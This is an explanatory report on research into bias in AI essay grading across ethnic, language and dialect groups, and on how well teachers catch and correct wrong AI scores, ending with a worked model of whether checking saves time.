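In the best-known test of AI grading by ethnicity, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o had the same scoring guide but no sample essays, and neither it nor the raters had information about students' race. According to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*, the model's average score was 2.8 and the raters' was 3.7. GPT-4o scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower, with an average of 3.2 compared with the raters' 4.3.

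Asian American students were also the strongest writers in the set, so a possible explanation is that GPT-4o squeezed scores toward the average. GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, while the human raters gave 732. The Hechinger Report, the education news site that first published the article, counts 1,221 essays to which humans gave a 5 and GPT-4o a 3. The human average for Asian American students was 0.6 above the average for everyone, and GPT-4o's was 0.4 above. A grader that shrank every student's distance from the average by a third would produce exactly that result without responding to ethnicity. The group averages can't separate this explanation from a penalty on Asian American students in particular, but an equal-score test could help to do so.

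Earlier systems erred in the other direction. A 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater engine tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores on the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, than human raters did. FutureEd's article suggests that some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs that people could see were off topic. A system built on BERT, an earlier language model, also scored Asian American students' reading answers higher than people did. A fairness result for one system is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same group of students.

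A later test of GPT-4o found much smaller group differences. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had the model score about 5,200 essays by American middle and high school students, also from 1 to 6. This time the instructions included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays given that score. The difference between the model's average and the human average was small or negligible in every racial group, and it was not statistically significant for Asian and Pacific Islander students.

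The sample essays may have helped, but the later test also used different essays. According to the instructions, 0.61 per cent of them scored 6, compared with 5.6 per cent in the ETS set. GPT-4o gave no 6s in the later test, but few students had earned one.

Burleigh and colleagues also found that GPT-4o scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations lower than Asian and Pacific Islander students, a medium-sized gap. The gap alone doesn't establish bias, because the human raters put the two groups in the same order. The researchers suggest an equal-score test as the next step.

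### Language that stands in for a group

Software can treat groups differently without knowing who is in them, because groups differ in how they write. The clearest large test covers second-language writers. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Google's open model Gemma 3 further on 480 scored TOEFL essays, then had it score 12,100 others from 2006 and 2007. The essays came in equal numbers from native speakers of 11 languages. ETS has published only a band (low, medium or high) for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores into the same bands.

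The model looks fair when judged by its error rate. It chose the same band as ETS for 75.6 to 79.8 per cent of essays in every language group, and matched ETS slightly more often for Japanese speakers (79.1 per cent) than for German speakers (76.5 per cent).

A comparison within each band gives a different result. Among essays that ETS rated high, the model put 85.6 per cent of those by German speakers in the right band but only 51.6 per cent of those by Japanese speakers, and placed the rest too low. Combined by region, Gayed's figures show that the model marked down 44 per cent of the high-rated essays by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers, and 21 per cent of those by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers. It raised about half of the European group's low-rated essays to medium, and about a third of the East Asian group's. In every band, the European group's average score was higher,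 by 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

The error-rate test misses this because the model's high accuracy on the many medium-scoring essays by Japanese speakers offsets its inaccuracy on their few high-scoring essays.

Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. ETS rated 61 per cent of the German speakers' essays high, against 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers', so a medium essay by a German speaker is probably nearer the top of the medium band than one by a Japanese speaker, and would then deserve a higher score. The model may also be responding to sentence patterns, ways of organising an argument or typical errors that the rubric doesn't count. Gayed can't separate the two explanations without the original half-point scores, and says both may contribute.

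Physics answers avoid part of this problem, because an expert can score what a student understands separately from how well the student writes. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) compares an expert's scores for understanding with those of eleven automated systems on 116 short answers by ninth-graders in Hamburg. The students had to explain why one astronaut cannot hear another shouting in space, but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. The expert scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding and from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, leaving out spelling and punctuation. Nine of the automated systems had learned from the expert's scores, and the other two were the LLM graders GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

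All eleven systems were more likely to underrate students' understanding when the writing was weaker. For each point lower on the language scale, the odds of underrating were 1.3 to 3.9 times higher, after allowing for how well the student understood the physics. The link was statistically significant for only five systems, which is not surprising with 116 answers to a single question. Only two systems significantly overrated well-written answers. Feser and Tschisgale's explanation for the underrating is that graders miss evidence of understanding when the wording is imprecise.

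Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a small experiment that changed the language of answers but kept their content the same. They wrote model answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal English and in non-native phrasing. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal language.

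Llama still took an average of 1.9 points off essays for informal English, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.6 for grammar errors. Qwen took off 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 for the same features. In mathematics and programming, most penalties were close to zero. The two largest were both in mathematics, where Qwen took off 0.4 points for non-native phrasing and Llama took off 0.35 for informal English. The Llama penalty was small enough to be chance.

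The researchers used only 20 essay questions and wrote the "student" answers themselves. It is also hard to completely change the style of an argumentative essay without affecting the quality of the argument. The mathematics result covers only answers that were originally good, with a human score of at least 7. A correct solution is easy to recognise in any wording, but a half-right explanation, like many of those about the astronauts, takes more interpretation, so weak wording can do more harm.

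### Dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, not just informal English. A grader that marks this grammar as wrong is applying the rules of a different variety of English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that speakers of the dialect often face discrimination in education, housing and work.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of tweets on personal traits from 1 to 5. They gave writers using African American English lower scores on positive traits and higher scores on negative ones than writers using standard American English. The bias was stronger when the models saw both varieties side by side, which is a reason for care when software compares two students' work directly, and perhaps also when it grades a whole class in one chat. Rating a person's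 character from tweets is a different task from scoring an essay against a rubric, so the size of the effect may not carry over to grading.

### Telling the software who the student is

Some grading software receives information about the student as well as the writing. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored writing by hypothetical eighth-graders. Its scores changed when the instructions mentioned the student's race, income or type of school, and were lower when the instructions mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school.

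The models' comments also change with what they are told about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a Stanford study, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They sent each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the writer, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student had a learning disability, and compared the words in the comments.

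When the instructions described the student as Hispanic or as an English learner, the comments dealt more with grammar and correct English. Students described as Black got more praise and more references to personal experience, while those described as white got more comments on evidence and the structure of their argument. GPT-4o once told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". For students described as having a learning disability, the comments used words such as "try", "easier" and "shorter" more often, and words such as "reasoning", "analysis" and "argument" less often.

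To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues counted how often the 20 words most typical of each description appeared in the comments. Leaving out common words and words about the essay topic, their share rose from 3.3 to 6.6 per cent for the learning-disability description and from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent for Black students. These increases overstate the shift. The researchers chose the 20 words from the same comments in which they then counted them, which made some rise almost certain, so the lists of words are better evidence than the percentages.

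The Stanford team tested comments, not scores, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier. A shift in comments can still harm students. For example, a student with a learning disability who is advised only to write shorter sentences gets less help with the argument, even if the score is right.

Teachers rarely type a student's race into a chatbot, but The Hechinger Report points out that learning platforms often already hold students' past results and language status, and that AI tools built into those platforms may have access to this information.

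Models can also guess a student's language background from an essay. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of 5,592 American school essays were native speakers of English, and had it score the essays in separate sessions. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 82 per cent of the time. But 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers, and answering "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six essay topics. The exception was distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o got 86 per cent right.

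When GPT-4o correctly guessed whether writers were native or non-native, its scoring errors were on average about 0.2 points larger for the non-native writers. The gap almost vanished when it guessed wrongly or gave no answer. This doesn't prove that the guess affects the score, because the model probably recognises non-native writers by unusual phrasing, which could affect the score directly. Gender made little difference to the scores.

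### Bias in the human scores

All three fairness tests treat the human score as correct, so they can find only the bias that the software adds. If human scorers give one group half a point less than its work deserves, and a scoring engine learns to copy them perfectly, its scores will match theirs for every student. The engine will pass all three tests and repeat the bias on each new exam.

It is hard to tell how biased human graders are, but England had an unusual chance to study this in 2020, when schools closed and exams were cancelled. Teachers had to give each 18-year-old the grade the student would most likely have got in the exam, and rank the students within each grade. *Systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2025) used the rankings to compare the lowest-ranked student in one grade with the highest-ranked student in the grade below. These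 two should be almost equally good, so if teachers are unbiased, neither side of the grade boundary should have noticeably more girls or more white students.

The students just above the line were 2.3 percentage points more likely to be female than those just below it and 1.2 points more likely to be white. They were 0.9 points less likely to qualify for free school meals, which go to children from low-income families. These figures are adjusted for exam results at 16, and without that adjustment the gaps are 3.2, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

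The main objection is that teachers may have drawn the lines where achievement really dropped. Students above the line would then be better, and more of them would be girls, since girls do better on average. In one of several checks, the researchers adjusted for earlier results in the same subject. The gap for girls stayed at 2.4 points, but the gap for free school meals shrank to 0.7 points with a margin of error nearly as large, so the evidence for it is weaker. Among 16-year-olds, a much bigger sample, the gaps were 1.4 points for girls, 1.0 for white students and only 0.2 for free school meals.

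These figures can't be compared directly with the gaps in AI scores, because they measure who falls above or below a grade cutoff, not points lost on an essay, and because the teachers knew the students they were judging. The human raters in the ETS test didn't know the students' race. But raters who don't know who a student is may still be swayed by language. Feser and Tschisgale cite earlier studies in which science teachers underrated the understanding of students who wrote less well, much as the eleven systems did.

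Biased human scores can't fully explain the results of that physics test, because the nine trained systems penalised weak language even though they learned from an expert who had tried to ignore language when scoring understanding. In the TOEFL test, the number of training essays from each language group didn't explain the gaps either. The training set contained 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers well below the average for their band and Spanish speakers slightly above it. Gayed's check didn't cover whether the human scores on those essays were fair.

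Adding more essays from an under-represented group might help in other cases, and a language model could write them cheaply. ETS researchers tried this with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* reports that the models could write essays for a named racial group, but that the mix of groups in the generated essays did not closely match the real one.

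### When automation narrows a gap and when it widens one

Software is most likely to narrow a scoring gap when the gap comes from information that the teacher has and the software doesn't. If teachers in England favoured some students because of impressions formed in class, software given only anonymous exam answers could not repeat that favouritism. Software can widen a gap when the human scorers already worked without seeing names and the software relies more heavily on polished language than they did.

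Comparisons of group averages are misleading when a grader squeezes scores into a narrower range. In the ETS test, Asian American students' lead over the average fell from 0.6 points to 0.4, but only because strong essays lost more points. Burleigh and colleagues warn that a strong writer from a historically low-scoring group may also miss the high score that a person would have given. A smaller gap between group averages is therefore not enough to call a grader fairer without evidence that students with equally good work now get more similar scores.

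In most schools a teacher will work with the software, and the two together may grade differently from either alone. *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, is a trial designed to measure this, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. The researchers planned to have 3,000 teachers mark the same handwritten script under different student names. A third would work alone, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant set up by the researchers to be either fair or harsh. The trial can show whether AI help shrinks or widens the effect of a name, and whether a harsh assistant lowers teachers' marks for everyone.

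Feser and Tschisgale see some promise in combining teacher and program grading, since the two may misjudge different students, and a disagreement would then flag an answer for another look. But if both mark down the same weakly written answer, it won't be flagged.

### What removing names does and doesn't fix

Removing names stops a human or automated grader from reacting to them, but for software the gain may be small. When Tan and colleagues replaced explicit descriptions of students with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the comments still shifted, but less and not as consistently. Removing profile data matters more, so a school that buys a grading tool should ask whether it passes race, disability or language status to the model.

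Anonymous grading doesn't change the writing, and in most of the studies above the software had no other information about the students. GPT-4o did not know the students' ethnicity in the ETS test, and Gayed gave the model only the essay and its topic. Jadhav and colleagues told the software to ignore style, but that didn't solve the problem. Anonymity also disadvantages some students with disabilities, since a teacher who doesn't know that a student has dyslexia can't make allowance for it.

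A better arrangement is to hide group information from the grader but give it to whoever checks the scores afterwards. Without that information, nobody can run the three fairness tests. Even with it, a single school will often have too few students in a group to learn much. Gayed's 12,100 essays included only 15 by German speakers that ETS had rated low. The model put three of them in the right band, an accuracy of 20 per cent, and one more correct rating would have raised that to 27 per cent. A class with four or five second-language writers can't produce a useful figure, so exam agencies, universities and groups of schools that can pool their results have to do this testing.

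## How well teachers catch wrong AI scores

Schools that use AI graders usually count on teachers to catch wrong scores before students see them. To check a score, a teacher reads the work, decides what it deserves, compares that with the software's score, and then changes the score or leaves it alone. A wrong score can get past the teacher at any of these steps.

### Where checking goes wrong

In autumn 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan asked five experienced teaching assistants on an economics course to mark essays as usual, then go through them again alongside GPT-4o's comments. Two assistants realised they had overlooked student mistakes, and two others had overlooked passages that met the rubric (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*).

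The assistants also read the rubric differently. Where it asked for a "thoughtful and well-reasoned solution", one expected a full explanation of why the solution would work, and another accepted an essay that only named one. A more detailed rubric does not remove the problem. Yu and colleagues found that two reviewers who graded the same 171 calculus quiz answers at Irvine with the same criteria gave the same score only about 45 per cent of the time, and often differed by several score levels. A teacher who disagrees with the software can't always be sure which of them is wrong, and it is easier to leave the score alone.

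To check the software's score, a teacher needs one of her own, and seeing the software's score first may change hers. Psychologists call this effect of a number on a later estimate anchoring. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with an invented report from an AI-text detector, which put the share of AI-written text at either 7 or 87 per cent. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower scores overall and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure. For about half of the teachers, the researchers also printed four ordinary, formulaic sentences in red. The effect of the detection figure on several of the scores depended on whether those sentences were in red.

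A detection figure is different from a score, and a teacher who believes software wrote a paper has some reason to mark down its originality. But the paper's logic was the same in every version. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used such a detector, so few of them knew from experience how far to trust one.

Changing a score also takes some confidence, because the teacher must be ready to defend the new one. Deference means keeping a score because of where it came from, not because the work supports it.

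### An experiment with deliberately wrong scores

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, PNAS Nexus, June 2026) tested deference directly in an experiment with 1,339 teachers from across Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10.

The score was always 5, which was wrong. Half of the teachers had a student with four right answers who deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh, and the other half had a student with one right answer who deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the score, and the rest that an AI had. The teachers then entered the score they thought the work deserved.

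Goulas and colleagues measured how many points each teacher's score was above or below the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh score (fair score 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient score (fair score 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

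Teachers corrected a harsh score less fully when they believed an AI had given it. The AI label left the student's score 0.30 points lower on a ten-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, region, age, experience and other characteristics. That is 22 per cent of the 1.38-point gap that remained when the score came from a colleague, and news reports have repeated the 22 per cent figure. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent.

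When the score was lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. A joint analysis of all the teachers is better evidence that the two cases differ, because the label mattered significantly more for harsh scores than for lenient ones. The title of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad, because the result holds only for scores that were too low.

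### Errors that survived under either label

Teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. When a score was 3 points too low, they restored on average a little over half of the missing points if it came from a colleague and a little under half if it came from an AI. They corrected lenient scores less, taking off on average about 1.1 of the 3 surplus points when the score came from a colleague and 1.2 when it came from an AI.

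Most of the error that remained after teachers checked the scores therefore had nothing to do with AI. A school would have much the same problem if it replaced its AI grader with a second teacher and asked the first to check the second's scores.

The suggested 5 probably pulled teachers' scores towards it, but the experiment can't show how strongly, because no group graded the work without a suggested score. Some teachers might have given a student with one right answer a 3 or a 4 anyway, for effort or out of reluctance to fail anyone. The comparison between the labels is fairly secure, because the effect of the label held up when Goulas and colleagues repeated the analysis with the fair score one point higher and one point lower.

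### Who deferred, and why

For harsh scores, the AI label had an effect of 0.46 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and could have been due to chance among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

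Goulas and colleagues conclude that the likely early adopters of AI are especially prone to accept its harsh scores, but the evidence for this is limited. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another don't prove that the groups differ, and for some comparisons, including age, the margins of error overlap. The researchers also advise caution. They suggest that humanities teachers defer more because humanities grading criteria are more open to interpretation, but in this experiment the humanities teachers had the same kind of right-or-wrong list as everyone else.

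To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked the teachers to rate the original grader from −5 to +5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers think teachers left more of the harsh AI's error in place because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. The researchers attribute 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh scores to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. These figures add up to more than 100 because the researchers estimated each one separately and the ratings overlap.

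This account is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, for harsh and lenient scores alike. If teachers leave more of an error in place when they think the grader is more able, they should have corrected the AI more than the colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent, and the AI's rating was closer to the colleague's when the score was harsh. That could explain why the gap in ratings was smaller for harsh scores, but not why teachers would defer more to a grader they rated lower.

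Another difficulty is that teachers rated the grader after entering their own score, so a teacher who had just left a 5 nearly unchanged may have rated the grader as competent in order to justify that decision. The researchers call the analysis suggestive, and the label's effect on scores is much better established than the reason for it.

The teachers had a low opinion of AI grading. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0 on the same scale, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.3. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the most surprising finding was the contrast between the teachers' opinions and their behaviour. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said.

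### How far the experiment applies to real grading

Checking was much easier in the experiment than it is in a classroom. Teachers were given a list of right and wrong answers, so they had little to do except compare the scores and decide. The error was also large, at 3 points out of 10, while many real AI scoring errors are smaller. Each teacher saw only one script. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the software or judge more independently. For subtle errors, relying more on the software seems likelier, because teachers can't correct mistakes they haven't noticed.

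However, the teachers had little at stake. The student was fictional, the survey took about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. A teacher who knows the student, and who may have to explain the score to a parent, has more reason to take care. The surveyed teachers were also older than Greek teachers overall, with an average age of 49 compared with 40, and more likely to have a doctorate.

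The Michigan team's main study is closer to ordinary marking. Between January and April 2025, 11 teaching assistants marked essays by 354 economics students, with AI help on one of the two assignments. The software, FeedbackWriter, ran on GPT-4o. For each of about 35 rubric items per essay, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the item and drafted a comment. To discourage overreliance, Lu and colleagues left the final comment box empty for the teaching assistant to fill in. But the software filled in the judgement in advance, and a teaching assistant who disagreed had to reverse it.

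Over 703 essays, the human assistants reversed 2,747 of the software's judgements, or 11.3 per cent. All of them said they reached their own verdict before looking at the software's. They clearly did not approve everything unread, and checking took them as long as marking without the software.

Graders with the same override rate can catch different numbers of errors, however. Suppose that software makes 100 judgements and gets 20 wrong. One grader changes 12 of the 100, ten rightly and two wrongly. That grader has caught half of the errors and added two new ones, which leaves 12 wrong judgements. Another grader also changes 12, all rightly, which leaves eight wrong. Both have an override rate of 12 per cent.

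Lu and colleagues did not count the errors that the assistants missed, but another part of their study allows a rough estimate. An expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 of the course's essays item by item, and disagreed with the software's method on 15.4 per cent of the 2,100 judgements. If the software was wrong that often on the essays the assistants checked, the assistants missed at least a quarter of its errors, even if every change they made was right. The true share could be lower, because the expert may have been stricter than the assistants or mistaken on some items.

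The override rate also varied between assignments. Assistants reversed 4.7 of the software's judgements per essay on first drafts of the first assignment and 0.7 on first drafts of the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer rubric. But the two groups of assistants swapped between assignments, so different people were checking the software's judgements on the second, which may explain part of the drop.

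The assistants who used the software also agreed more closely with one another on scores. They may have marked better, or the software may have influenced them all in the same direction.

### Harsh and lenient errors

The Michigan assistants found the software stricter than they were, and several preferred this. When it marked an item as missing, they went back to the essay to look for it, but they were less likely to check items it marked as met. One assistant said that if the software rated something as good when it wasn't, "I might skip over something."

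The two studies measure different things, so the Greek teachers' greater deference to an AI's harsh scores need not conflict with the Michigan findings. The Michigan assistants had to notice the error, which is easier when a judgement is harsh. The Greek teachers had a list that already exposed the error, and they had to decide whether to overrule the score. Both studies suggest that lenient errors are harder to remove, since the assistants worried more about missing them and the Greek teachers left more of them in place whichever label they saw.

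LLM graders tend to give weak work too much credit, and teachers have little reason to check a reassuring score that comes with a page of encouraging comments.

### Why check at all?

In 2025 Jisc, which supports British colleges and universities with digital technology, began a year-long pilot to find out whether AI could reduce the work of marking. Colleges and universities tried three products made for education, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, as well as assistants built on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc set few rules, but one was that a person must oversee any AI marking of students' work.

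Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, which Tom Moule wrote for the pilot, describes two ways oversight went wrong. In the first, which Moule calls "unintentional steering", the AI's feedback arrives as a complete evaluation and influences educators who should be reviewing it critically. In the second, minimal checking, a marker scans the work and the feedback and clicks "next".

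Moule first thought markers did minimal checking because they lacked diligence, but he came to see a logic in it. The software was meant to save work, so markers expected to be able to trust it to some extent. He asks "what is the purpose of using AI at all?" if they have to put significant effort into reviewing both the essay and the feedback.

Jisc gathered these findings from community sessions, feedback forms and conversations with participants. It did not measure how often steering or minimal checking happened, or how many wrong scores resulted. The pilot is good evidence that markers notice these problems in their own practice. The Greek teachers had a clear list of right and wrong answers and still left much of the error uncorrected, which fits the pilot's account of why markers check lightly better than it fits carelessness.

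In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026), Moule suggests that AI may let academics give richer, faster feedback for the same effort, instead of saving them time. Using AI this way removes the pressure to skim but gives up the pilot's original aim.

### Warnings

An easy remedy is to tell teachers that the software makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this kind of warning in three experiments, though not with teachers. Volunteers imagined they were doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A script presented as an AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten, always for the same kind of sample.

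In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. On the samples that the AI got wrong, students told about its errors made mistakes 13 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those told about its accuracy and 29 per cent for those told nothing. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the task. Without a warning, students relied on the AI more as the task went on.

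A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also helped. In the second experiment, with 198 people, it cut errors on the same kind of trap from about 30 per cent to 17 per cent. The third experiment added a group who sorted the samples without AI. People with AI help made more mistakes than this group, even when they had read the warning.

The warnings did not work by improving people's estimates of how often the AI failed. In the first experiment, the students with no information estimated its error rate most accurately (22 per cent, against a true figure of about 17) but followed its bad advice most often. Knowing that one recommendation in six is wrong doesn't help anyone tell which one. A banner saying "AI scores may contain errors" doesn't help teachers find the wrong scores either, though it may make them more cautious in general.

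The AI also affected people's judgement after it was turned off. In the second experiment, people who had not seen the warning still misjudged about 28 per cent of the samples the AI used to get wrong, twice the rate of those who had seen the warning. If the same thing happens with grading, a teacher who has spent a term approving an AI's scores may begin to mark the way the AI does. However, sorting cells by colour is much simpler than judging an essay, and nobody in these experiments had professional experience to rely on.

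### Showing reasons

An AI grader can also give reasons for its scores, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps teachers spot wrong ones. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it. They also cite a review of many experiments that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

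Explanations can make a score more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *The impact of explainable AI on teachers trust and acceptance*, a study of 41 chemistry teachers, those who understood an AI's explanations better also trusted its recommendations more and accepted them more readily. That helps when the recommendations are right, but if explanations raise acceptance of wrong scores just as much, teachers will catch fewer errors. The study did not test whether the teachers could tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

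Reasons probably help most when the teacher can check them against the work. In Michigan, assistants who were surprised by the software's judgement could look for the reason in the highlighted sentences and the text around them. One assistant said that disagreements led to "a more thorough job". But highlighting also draws attention away from the other sentences, as the red print did in the detector experiment. It may therefore steer teachers who haven't yet formed an opinion of the work, though it may help those who have.

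The researchers who ran the Greek experiment have designed a trial to settle some of this. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade short pieces of work with no AI, with an AI's suggested score, or with the same score plus a one-sentence reason and some context about the task. Some of the suggested scores would be wrong, so the trial can show whether reasons help teachers reject bad scores or only make them accept more scores of every kind. The first experiment had no group of teachers who saw no suggestion. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

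### Marking before seeing the AI's output

Jisc's preferred remedy is to change the order of work. In what Moule calls dual marking, the educator reads the student's work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The educator then comments on the AI's draft, and the software uses both sets of notes to write a second version. Before the trial, some of the Michigan assistants had also asked to reach their own judgement first and read the AI's suggestions afterwards.

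If teachers write down their own score before seeing the AI's, the AI's score can't anchor that first judgement, and they can see where they disagree with it. The Saudi lecturer who graded exam papers before looking at Claude's scores could find and reread the answers on which the scores differed. The AI may still have influenced the final scores, but the record of the original ones shows which changed.

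There is little direct evidence, because no study described here assigned some teachers to mark first and others to see the AI's score first. The Greek teachers saw the score together with the work. The Michigan assistants said they judged the work first, but the software's verdict was on the same screen.

Jisc's version also leaves teachers with no marks of their own to compare with the AI's scores for each criterion. To save time, the teacher concentrates on the work's overall quality and standout features, while the AI assesses each criterion and writes the feedback. But scores for single criteria can be much further off than totals, as the British bioscience essays showed. Marking first protects only the judgements that the teacher makes, and making all of them would mean marking the whole essay.

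Graide, one of the products in the pilot, looks for patterns that connect features of students' work with comments the educator has already given, and suggests those comments when similar work comes up. It does this without a large language model. The educator then has to check that each suggestion matches their earlier judgement. Moule compares this to a master checking an apprentice's work.

Teachers can recognise their own comments more easily than they can evaluate a stranger's, and if a suggested comment sways them, it is at least their own opinion. But they see the suggestion along with the work, so an early mistake can spread to every similar answer and look familiar each time. The software may also match an unusual answer to a comment that the teacher wrote about something else. Dual marking would catch both problems more reliably, but it requires a fresh reading of every piece of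 work.

Jisc has not measured how many wrong scores either method catches. A school could find out by copying the Greek design. It would put a few deliberately wrong scores into a batch, count how many the teachers correct, and restore the right scores before any student sees them.

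## When checking takes more time than it saves

Schools buy grading software mainly to save teachers' time, but checking its scores uses up some of the time saved. Whether a teacher still saves time overall depends on how long hand grading takes, how many students there are, how carefully the teacher checks and how often the software is wrong. A school can estimate most of these before buying the software.

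### The time account

Let m be the minutes a teacher needs to grade one script (one student's piece of work) by hand. With software, the teacher's time per script is:

Time per script = S/N + c + e·d·r + e·(1 − d)·a·t

The values in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Minutes to grade one script by hand | 10 |
| S | Minutes to set up the software for the assignment | 120 |
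| N | Number of scripts | 120 |
| c | Minutes to check one script | 4 |
| e | Share of scripts that the software scores wrongly | 0.2 |
| d | Share of those errors that the teacher catches | 0.6 |
| r | Minutes to correct one error | 8 |
| a | Share of missed errors that students contest | 0.3 |
| t | Minutes the teacher spends on each contested score | 15 |

The first term is the set-up time spread over the class, and the second is the time spent checking. The third is the time spent correcting errors the teacher catches, and the fourth is the time spent on errors that the teacher misses and that later lead to complaints.

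With these values the four terms are 1, 4, 0.96 and 0.36 minutes, or about 6.3 minutes in all. The teacher saves 3.7 minutes on each script and more than seven hours on the whole class. If each check takes 8 minutes instead of 4, the total rises to about 10.3 minutes, and grading without the software would be faster. The software saves time only if each check takes less than about 7.7 minutes.

An error rate of 20 per cent for whole scripts can result from a much lower rate for individual answers. If software misgrades 2 per cent of answers, and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of ten-question scripts contain at least one error.

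Checking takes by far the most time. Even with software that never made a mistake, a teacher who went on checking as before would spend 5 minutes a script, only 1.3 minutes less than with software that gets one script in five wrong. A more accurate model therefore saves little time by itself. Large savings come only if teachers check less, or check only some of the scripts.

At about 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, four minutes is enough to read a 1,000-word essay once but not to compare it with the rubric. The expert who judged some of the Michigan essays item by item needed about 13 minutes for each.

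A teacher who checks properly still has to read and judge the work, and saves time only on writing comments. One Michigan assistant told Lu and colleagues that "the main time is writing those comments". Software should therefore save the most time on assignments that need long comments, and the least on short answers that get only a score.

The account leaves out a few smaller demands on time in both AI-assisted and hand grading. Students also query scores that turn out to be right. If one in 20 of the students with correct scores did so, that would add 0.6 minutes a script. But students contest hand-graded scores too, so m should be a little higher than the time spent grading.

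### Saving time by checking less carefully

A teacher can lower c by checking faster, but d is likely to fall too. The next table varies c and d and keeps the other illustrative values the same. Grading all 120 scripts by hand would take 20 hours.

| Checking | c | d | Minutes per script | Hours for the class | Students left with a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 8 | 0.9 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 2 |
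| Moderate | 4 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 7 |
| Hasty | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 13 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 17 |

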